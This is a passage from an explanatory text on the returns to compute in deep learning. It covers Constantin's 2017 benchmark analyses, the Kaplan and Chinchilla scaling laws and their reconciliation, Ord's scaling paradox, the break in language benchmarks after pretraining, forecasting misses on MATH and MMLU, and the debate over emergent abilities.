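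Constantin was right that deep learning brought no jump in question answering. Whether the slope changed depends on where the earlier trend starts. Scores rose by 0.024 a year from 2013 to 2016, which is faster than the 0.018 a year from 2007 to 2013 but slower than the 0.035 a year from 2005 to 2013, which includes the earlier jump.

The paraphrase test asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. A program that always answers yes is right on 66.5% of the 1,725 test pairs. According to ACL's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, the best result came from matrix factorization, which compresses word counts into a short list of numbers for each sentence. Neural networks reached 76.8% in 2011 and 78.6% in 2015, and NLP-progress' *Semantic textual similarity* gives 76.2% for a network from 2017. Sampling error is about two points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain,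 but these results show no sign that deep learning broke from the earlier trend.

Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, described the same pattern before Constantin did. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), he wrote that gains on higher-level language tasks had been only modest, without the "sudden 25% or 50% error reductions" of speech and object recognition. He also thought that most of the gains had come from word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, rather than from depth itself. A year later, Google's translation system achieved reductions in that range, with errors falling by 25% to 49% in the six language directions if we count error as the distance from a perfect rating of 6.

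### Baidu's experiment with more processors

The claim that image recognition had sublinear returns was based on an experiment at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Wu, Yan and colleagues (*Deep Image*, 2015) built a supercomputer called Minwa for training neural networks, and timed one network on different numbers of GPUs. The network processed images 47 times as fast on 64 GPUs as on one, and reached 80% accuracy 24.7 times as fast on 32 GPUs as on one.

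Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve over training time, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Constantin reasoned that doubling the GPUs roughly doubles training speed, so with a fixed deadline it has the same effect as training for twice as long. Once accuracy has levelled off, doubling the GPUs adds little.

This is correct for that one network. If A(h) is its accuracy after h hours on a single GPU, then n GPUs running for T hours give an accuracy of about A(e·n·T), where e is the share of their combined speed that they achieve in practice. 32 GPUs ran 24.7 times as fast as one, so e was 77%. Since this hardware loss was fairly small, most of the diminishing returns came from A rising more slowly as h grows.

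But a learning curve for one network is a poor measure of the returns to compute in image recognition. The network's size was fixed, so its accuracy had to level off once it had learned what it could. A team with twice the compute can train a larger network, whose accuracy levels off at a higher point. To measure returns for the field, we would need the best result at each level of compute across networks of all sizes. Wu and colleagues used a larger network, higher-resolution images and more training examples than earlier teams when they tried to set a record. They accepted that more work on methods might give the same results with less compute, but wrote that "human effort is precisely what we want to avoid".

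The inference also depends on which part of the S-curve we look at. Near the start, where the curve is getting steeper, doubling the GPUs could more than double accuracy, and the same argument would imply superlinear returns.

Wu and colleagues at Baidu reported a record top-5 error rate of 4.58%, against a previous best of 4.82%, but the record was disputed. According to ImageNet (2015), the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit results to the test server at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. On five days in March, the team made more than 40 submissions.

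Repeated testing lets a team pick its luckiest result. If 200 equally good entries made independent errors on 100,000 test images, the best would beat the average by about 0.18 percentage points, or three-quarters of the claimed lead. Baidu's entries were probably similar, which makes luck less important, but the team could also have used the scores to decide which methods to develop.

The organisers said that the team's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked it to stay out of the contest for 12 months, and the team apologised. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reported that Baidu dismissed Ren Wu, the paper's lead author, after a review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. The breach gives no reason to doubt the timings that Constantin used, since measuring one network's speed on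 different numbers of GPUs doesn't involve the test server.

### The February correction

In February 2017, Constantin published a follow-up that used log error instead of accuracy. She plotted it over time for six image benchmarks and redrew her ImageNet graph. All of the graphs showed continued improvement, except possibly MNIST, and some, including ImageNet, looked like straight lines. This removed the evidence for a slowdown. It also removed the contrast between images and games, because progress looked steady on both log error and Elo, which are logarithmic scales.

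She then went further and concluded that marginal returns to GPUs and training data had been more or less constant. A straight line over time doesn't show that. Suppose log error L, in base 2, rises by r each year while compute C doubles g times a year. After t years,

L = L₀ + r·t and C = C₀·2^(g·t).

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

L = L₀ + (r/g)·log₂(C/C₀).

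In terms of the error rate E, this is E = E₀·(C/C₀)^(−r/g), a power law with a scaling exponent of r/g. Each doubling of compute lowers log error by the same amount, so each additional GPU lowers it by less than the one before.

Suppose the exponent is ½ and ten GPUs give an error rate of 16%. It takes 40 GPUs to reach 8%, 160 to reach 4% and 640 to reach 2%. Halving the error rate takes 30 extra GPUs the first time, 120 the next and 480 after that. If the number of GPUs quadruples every two years, the log of the error rate still falls in a straight line over time.

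Marginal returns could be constant in another unit, the average number of images per mistake. That would require an exponent of 1, meaning that errors halve each time compute doubles. ImageNet winners halved their errors about every 16 months between 2012 and 2015. If their compute also doubled every 16 months, the exponent was 1. If it doubled every eight months, the exponent was ½, and if it doubled only every 24 months, in line with Moore's law, the exponent was 1.5. A graph of errors over time doesn't show which exponent is right. All three exponents also include gains that came from better network designs rather than compute.

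The practical advice in the follow-up holds up better than the claim about marginal returns. Constantin expected that doing the same thing with more resources would bring steady improvement, at least for a while. Under a power law it does, if compute grows by the same factor each year. If the same number of GPUs were added each year instead, progress would keep slowing.

### Sensory data, training data and compute

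Constantin speculated that deep learning works best on sensory data such as images and sound, and less well on symbols. She thought convolutional networks imitate the structure of the brain's sensory cortex, and that the learning method behind DeepMind's Atari programs might resemble the way animals learn to move. Manning had similarly guessed in 2015 that dramatic gains might be possible only in signal processing.

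One of Constantin's examples was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. DeepMind's program found the best strategy, tunnelling through the wall to hit the bricks from behind. But it moved the paddle jerkily and didn't place it where the ball was about to land, so it seemed not to have learned the simple law of how the ball bounces. She wondered whether deep learning could recognise patterns without grasping the principles behind them.

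Go and translation already fit this idea poorly. A Go position is an abstract arrangement of stones, though someone could count Go as a kind of vision because AlphaGo's networks processed the board as an image. The same argument doesn't work for translating written French and German.

The amount of training data explains the pattern about as well. ImageNet's contest had 1.2 million training images, while the paraphrase test had 4,076 pairs of sentences. A network that has to learn its own features from a few thousand examples is at a serious disadvantage against a system that uses features designed by experts. Google trained on 36 million pairs of sentences for French and 5 million for German, and the networks did better in both cases. The match isn't perfect, because the gain was larger for German, which had less data.

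Compute is another possible explanation. Constantin warned that the jumps in images and speech might be no larger than extra processing power would have produced anyway. The rough estimates of how much compute the older methods would have needed make that unlikely to be the full explanation. Her caveat may be more relevant to language, where she saw no jump. Training Google's basic French model took 96 GPUs about six days, roughly 50 times as many GPU-days as AlexNet. Nobody had much reason to use that much compute on 4,076 pairs of sentences. The paraphrase and analogy results are therefore weak evidence about what large networks could do with language.

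### What Constantin expected next

One of Constantin's testable expectations, from January, was that far-superhuman ability was more likely in game-like fields than elsewhere. She reasoned that returns to compute were linear in games but sublinear in images and probably in language. The February correction undermines this reasoning, because the difference came largely from the choice of units, but she didn't withdraw the forecast.

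If the sensory-data hypothesis were right, deep learning should do especially well in arcade games and robotics, and language should remain difficult. A large jump above the old trend in language would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, particularly on tasks that need reasoning with concepts, such as the SAT analogies. She allowed that chess engines based on deep learning might improve a good deal with tuning, and they soon did.

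In February, Constantin predicted that deep learning would not get more out of each GPU as the number of GPUs grew. Faster progress over time would not directly contradict her prediction, because developers could produce it by increasing compute more quickly.

In her January post, Constantin found no empirical evidence that the deep-learning algorithms of the time would lead in the near future to general AI, meaning a single system that can handle many kinds of task. She agreed with Miles Brundage that researchers had found general methods for building narrow systems but had not yet built general systems. She had looked for data on how well systems generalise from one field to another and found none. Her own graphs couldn't measure this because each tracked performance on a single task.

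## Scaling laws put numbers on the returns, 2017 to 2022

Published records are a poor way to measure returns to compute, because designs, datasets and budgets change between records. From 2017, researchers increasingly ran controlled experiments instead. They took one design, trained dozens or hundreds of models of different sizes by the same recipe, and fitted a curve to the results, as others later did for Hex and Connect Four. Such a curve is usually called a scaling law, although it only summarises measurements.

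### Error and training data in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment at Baidu. For each field, they took a leading network and a large training set, and cut the data into samples, each about twice the size of the last. For each sample, they searched for the network size and settings that gave the lowest error on data they had set aside. The project used about 50 years of GPU time.

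In every field, error fell as a power law in the number of training examples:

| Task | Measure | Exponent | Fall with ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Images, one guess | Error rate | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
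| Images, five guesses | Error rate | 0.488 | 67% | 4 times |
| Speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |

Language models improved far more slowly than image or speech models. The choice of error measure doesn't fully explain the gap, because the exponent for image classification was still 0.35 when Hestness and colleagues measured it by loss.

Better network designs lowered error by about the same proportion at every sample size and barely changed the exponent. Two quite different word-prediction networks had exponents of 0.066 and 0.070, and two speech networks had 0.299 and 0.296. If this holds generally, a better method lowers error once but doesn't change how quickly error then falls with more data. That one-time gain can still be valuable where the curve is shallow. A better training procedure cut the loss on character prediction by about 5%, which at that task's exponent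 is equivalent to having 70% more data. The evidence covers only a handful of designs, though, and on the largest samples error was higher than the fitted curve predicted until the team retuned the settings.

These exponents describe returns to data, but we can roughly convert them to returns to compute. Training compute grows with network size times the number of examples. The size of the best image networks grew as the 0.57 power of the amount of data, so compute grew as about the 1.57 power. The exponent for compute is therefore 0.309/1.57, or 0.20, which means that halving an image classifier's errors would take about 34 times as much compute. The same calculation gives an exponent of 0.04 for predicting words.

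### A power law for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied language in much more detail in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the network design behind most large language models, to predict the next token of web text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 14%. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Here it is 7.4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

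The models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The ratio of its width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on loss. Three formulas summarised the results, each for the case where only one factor is scarce:

- L = (8.8×10¹³/N)^0.076 for the number of parameters N,
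- L = (5.4×10¹³/D)^0.095 for the number of training tokens D,
- L = (3.1×10⁸/C)^0.050 for training compute C, in units of 8.64×10¹⁹ operations.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The same gain looks larger in perplexity. If the loss falls by 11%, from 3 to 2.67, perplexity falls by 28%, from 20 to 14.5.

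A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text.

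Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and another model had 530 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best model size in three ways. The simplest was to fix a compute budget C, train models of many sizes on it and see which had the lowest loss. Across nine budgets, the best size grew as C^0.49. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Model size and the amount of text should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute.

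The third method fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little training text. With a fixed compute budget C, D = C/(6N), so the best split between model size and data is given by the N that minimizes the loss. At this minimum, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer reduces the loss. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

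*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the constants to E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These show what was wrong with Gopher. The table's other column shows Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with nearly the same compute to test their conclusion.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
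| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Loss with both terms and E | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's performance suffered far more from too little training text than from too few parameters. According to the formula, a model with the right balance of text and parameters could have matched it with about half the training compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task and took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. In a smaller comparison, two models were each trained with 10²¹ operations, and the 2.8-billion-parameter one sized by Hoffmann's method beat the 4.7-billion-parameter one sized by Kaplan's.

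The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers now often exceed it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists about 143 tokens per parameter for Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 286 for its successor and 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model with about 34 billion parameters could match that Llama 3 model's loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would need four times as much compute each time it was used. This estimate extends the formula well beyond the amounts of text it was fitted to. As with Hex, more training can replace some of the compute used later.

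### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to a network. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model, so when a run stopped early, the learning rate had barely begun to fall and the loss was higher than it needed to be.

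Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then removed one difference at a time and measured the exponent for the best model size:

| Change, added to those above it | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
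| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

(The first figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had adjusted a raw estimate of 0.88 down to 0.73.) The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the last step reached Hoffmann's answer without shrinking the learning rate. Warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from almost nothing, mattered more. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and some small models would ideally have finished training before it ended. They had to use extra text to get past it, which made it look as if larger models needed hardly any more text than small ones.

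Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) identified the largest cause of the discrepancy between the two laws, almost entirely from published figures. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can use. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but half of the parameters in a model with about 20 million. When Pearce and Song applied Hoffmann's formula to models as small as Kaplan's and left out the same parameters, the exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

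*Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the discrepancy to Kaplan's use of measurements from early in training, before the models had converged. Hoffmann gave a similar explanation, but Porian's experiment is evidence that this was not the main cause.

Hoffmann's study also contained an error. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The reported uncertainty ranges were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a 2025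 study by Schaeffer and colleagues found that the result held under sizeable perturbations.

### The loss that compute cannot remove

The constant E in Hoffmann's formula is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. Mislabelled examples have a similar effect in classification. Kaplan's formula has no such constant, although his team accepted that the curve must flatten eventually.

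Leaving out the floor makes the exponent much smaller. Pearce and Song compare one of Kaplan's estimates for compute, 0.057, with 0.178 for the part of the loss above the floor in Hoffmann's corrected formula. When they simulated small models from Hoffmann's formula and fitted a curve without a floor, the exponent fell to between 0.066 and 0.069. That is close to Kaplan's estimate, so Kaplan's and Hoffmann's studies mostly agree about the underlying data.

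An exponent of 0.178 means that halving the loss above the floor, E, takes about 49 times more compute, whereas Kaplan's formula requires about a million times more to halve the total loss. Hoffmann's formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, only 0.16 above E, so halving the excess would lower the total by 4%. Kaplan's formula would predict a cut of 18% from the same increase in compute. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss.

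The floor is also hard to estimate, because nobody has trained a model close to it. Correcting the fit raised the estimated floor, E, from 1.69 to 1.82 and reduced the estimated gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor from 0.23 to 0.16. The floor also depends on the text and how that text is split into tokens, so it isn't a fixed property of English.

### Returns across whole fields

Researchers also studied many more published records than before. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues examined 1,058 papers on images, translation and other tasks. They defined performance as the inverse of the error rate and estimated the power k in compute = performance^k. The scaling exponent for error is then 1/k.

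| Task | k | Scaling exponent | Compute to halve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical best case | 4 | 0.25 | 16 times |
| Answering questions about a text | 7.7 | 0.13 | 200 times |
| ImageNet, compute for one use of the network | 9 | 0.11 | 500 times |
| ImageNet, compute for training | 14 | 0.07 | 16,000 times |
| Locating objects, finding names in text, translation | About 50 | 0.02 | 10¹⁵ times |

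Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many. If the network has to grow in step with the data, compute grows as the square of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute.

The ImageNet exponent for training, 0.07, is much worse than the 0.20 from Hestness's controlled experiment. One likely reason is that the standard ImageNet training set stayed at 1.2 million images while networks grew, whereas Hestness's team increased both together. Published papers also include many networks whose designers weren't trying to use compute efficiently. When Thompson and colleagues measured the compute needed to run a network once, it explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Adding the date of each paper explained another 12% and suggested that three years of better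 methods improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

The best ImageNet error rate at the time was 11.5%, counting only the first guess. By extrapolating, they estimated that reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost roughly $100 billion. A curve in which compute grows exponentially with performance fitted the data about equally well, but gave a cost of $10¹⁹. The two curves are almost identical over a short range, because C^(−α) is close to 1 − α·ln C when α is small, but they diverge far outside that range.

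Thompson's team used these sums to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become, and didn't expect anyone to spend that much. By 2022 the best error rate on ImageNet was about 9%, an improvement that would require 9 to 31 times more compute under their power laws. That was still far from the 5% target, though mislabelled photographs account for part of the remaining errors. The team's broader warning, that costs would soon hold deep learning back, has not come true for language models, because developers have kept raising their budgets.

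Thompson and colleagues chose the logarithmic curve in their 2022 study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For protein folding, each tenfold increase in compute brought predicted shapes 6.7 points closer to the real ones on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a gain of 30 points takes about 30,000 times more compute. Growth in compute explained 49% to 94% of the variation in performance across the five fields, though some of that is probably due to better methods, as with the chess slope.

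The same team expected improvement to slow once chips stopped getting cheaper, because each further step would then cost about ten times as much as the one before. This forecast is also conditional, and larger budgets can delay the slowdown for as long as someone will pay for them.

### Why error might follow a power law

Older statistical theory mostly predicts exponents of 0.5 or 1 for data, well above nearly all the exponents that Hestness and Hoffmann measured. More recently, theorists have tried to derive the exponent from the structure of the data.

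*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) draws on an idea that relates the slope of the loss curve to the data's dimension, the number of independent ways in which examples can differ. Suppose the data has d dimensions and a network with N parameters can divide that space into about N cells. Each cell then has a width of about N^(−1/d). If the true pattern is smooth and the network fits a straight line inside each cell, the error is proportional to the square of the width. Loss measured as squared error is then proportional to the fourth power of the width, so it falls as N^(−4/d). More complicated data has a larger d and a shallower curve, because halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many cells.

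The theory gives very different dimensions for text depending on how we treat the floor. Hoffmann's corrected exponent for model size, 0.348, implies about 12 dimensions, and Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that such theories explain why error falls as a power law but not why it eventually levels off.

In another theory, from Michaud and colleagues, a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the kth most common skill matters in a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+a). Once the model has learned n skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, loss is a power law in model size. The curve is smooth even if the model learns each skill suddenly, because the loss averages over a huge number of them. Neumann and Gros found a similar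 pattern of frequencies in the positions of some board games.

In both theories the exponent comes from the data, not the network, which fits Hestness's finding that better designs don't steepen the curve. Fitting a power law is weak evidence for either theory, though, because d and a can be chosen to match almost any exponent. A proper test needs accurate exponents and a separate measurement of the data's dimension or of how often each skill comes up. Besiroglu and colleagues note that theorists, including Michaud, had taken an interest in Hoffmann's original estimates.

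### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have misread these laws as good news. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by the research organisation Forethought, he accepts that AI has improved remarkably as developers scaled it up, but argues that the laws behind the spending show very poor returns. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had halved the error by using a million times more compute, and that halving it again would take another million times more. He called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship", however many orders of magnitude it holds over.

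Ord's arithmetic follows from Kaplan's exponent. Hoffmann's formula adds a floor, which is loss that no amount of compute can remove. Halving the loss above that floor takes about 49 times as much compute, so Ord's argument is weaker if we count only that part. It is stronger if we count total loss, which falls even more slowly than Kaplan predicted.

The main reply is that a small drop in loss can mean a large gain in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them depend on spelling, grammar and common phrases. If one token in 10,000 depends on solving a hard problem, and a model raises its probability of getting that token right from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.00045. In Michaud's theory, the skills that a model learns last contribute little to the loss because they are rarely needed. Some of those skills may still be the ones people would pay most for.

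Chinchilla and Gopher roughly illustrate how a small drop in loss can accompany a larger drop in exam mistakes. On Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's 7.75, so its loss was 4% lower. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, making 19% fewer mistakes. Expert forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of the Wikipedia text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, which would make the true drop in loss smaller and the contrast with MMLU greater. But this is one pair of models, and the gains were uneven across subjects. Accuracy rose from 49% to 67% in conceptual physics but fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics.

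Ord's argument is about how much compute it takes to reduce loss by a given amount, and the reply is about how much that reduction is worth, so both can be right. Scaling laws for loss don't measure what the reduction is worth, and some language tasks improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, similarly suggests that logarithmic returns to the compute used to run a model may still be well worth paying for if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem and a $100 query can't.

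Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that "compute" in these laws is an abstract amount of work, which leaves out most details of how a developer carries it out. Two developers on the same curve can therefore pay very different amounts for the same compute, and a developer who gets more work out of each chip can keep moving along the curve despite diminishing returns. The laws also assume a fixed training recipe. Developers keep changing theirs, which is one way loss can fall faster than the old exponents imply, as it did at OpenAI in 2026.

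## Language models leave the earlier trend, 2018 to 2023

In January 2017 Constantin found no sign that deep learning had beaten the earlier trend in language. That changed in 2018, when researchers began training large networks on raw text and then adapting them to particular tasks.

### Pretraining on raw text

The most successful of these networks were transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes how relevant other tokens in the passage are and mixes in information from them in proportion. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", the network can use information from "trophy" directly when it processes "it". Recurrent networks read one token at a time and have to carry forward information from earlier tokens, while a transformer can process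 a whole training passage at once, which makes good use of graphics processors.

During pretraining, the network predicts hidden or upcoming tokens in ordinary text. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it a little more on labelled examples of the task they care about. The paraphrase test, on which deep networks had trailed older methods, has only a few thousand sentence pairs. These are far too few to learn English from, but they may be enough to teach the task to a network already pretrained on a large amount of English text.

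One model can improve at many tasks by learning to predict text, because many kinds of knowledge help with prediction. Grammar helps with almost every token, and facts help with names and dates. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay by the writer Gwern, suggests that models memorise a huge number of facts before they learn to reason, because reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next token.

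OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) often didn't need fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters. According to the same essay, many researchers at first found GPT-3 disappointing because it was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor but brought only moderate gains on benchmarks.

### Scores before and after 2018

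GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, averages the scores on nine language tasks, including that paraphrase test. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, trace its first year or so, and Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, add the figure for May 2019 and the human estimate:

| System | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best baseline with pretrained word vectors only | 63.7 |
| System based on ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network | 66.5 |
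| GPT, a transformer from OpenAI | 72.8 |
| BERT, a transformer from Google | 80.2 |
| Best system, 24 May 2019 | 83.9 |
| Best system, early July 2019 | 88.4 |
| People with brief instructions and 20 examples per task | 87.1 |

GLUE has no scores from before 2018, so its break from the earlier trend can only be estimated using another task's rate of improvement. The best scores on the ACL's question-answering task rose by 2.4 points a year between 2013 and 2016. At that rate, GLUE's gain of 24.7 points would have taken about ten years. Subtracting the time it actually took leaves a jump of nine years. Using Nangia and Bowman's launch score of 70.0 would reduce the jump to between six and seven years. Both estimates are rough because the tasks and scoring differ.

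Wang and colleagues responded with SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks. BERT with extra training scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8, and the team expected this gap to be hard to close. Less than two years after SuperGLUE's launch in May 2019, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, according to AI Index (2021), a yearly survey of the field.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Guessing gets half of the questions right, and people get about 95%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs in a 2016 contest scored 58% on 60 related questions,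 and the others did no better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first score above chance on the original 285 sentences was 57.1%, in 2018. Pretrained language models then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November, on nearly the same sentences.

Accuracy rose from 50% in 2011 to 57.1% in 2018, or about one point a year. At that rate, the next 33 points would have taken more than 30 years, or about 65 years if progress is measured in log error. Sampling error makes the earlier rate very uncertain. But even if the 2018 system's true accuracy was at the top of its 95% range, about 63%, the jump would still equal about 14 years of earlier progress, above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

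It is less clear how much common sense improved. Kocijan and colleagues cite a study which found that simple word associations give away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, people repair roofs more often than they repair trees. Another team changed the training and scoring to remove clues of this kind, and the models' accuracy fell considerably. The models were also trained on so much text that it may have included some of the answers. The break in benchmark scores is still very large, but it overstates the break in common sense by an unknown amount.

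### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test vision.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
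|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise about 6 points from its 2021 level of 6.9%, but it rose 43. They had expected it to reach 52% in 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

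Small prizes and a clumsy interface that limited how wide a range forecasters could enter may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also predicted slow progress. It found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial gains would need better algorithms. Minerva, the Google model that set the 2022 record, combined a larger language model with a change of method. It was trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, wrote out its working, and chose its final answer by majority vote among many attempts.

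Forecasts made in 2022 for the following June were better. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports results of 69.6% for MATH and 86.4% for MMLU, both well within the ranges predicted by him and by the forecasting site Metaculus. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (people with strong general forecasting records) at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH would pass 55% by 2024.

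Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, but this doesn't show that they always underestimate AI. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, mentioned in an analysis by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters overestimated progress. Steinhardt's contest covered only four benchmarks, and both large misses were on language model performance.

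All these language benchmarks are now saturated, meaning top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models. By 2025, models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

### Smooth loss and sudden scores

Pretraining loss fell smoothly as language models grew, but performance on some tasks improved suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models began to add three-digit numbers at about 2×10²² operations of training compute, and four- and five-digit numbers at about 3×10²³.

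A score that stays flat as models grow can still rise with more compute. One task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "board" in "room and board" and in "he nailed boards across the windows". GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the network's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times more compute.

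Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

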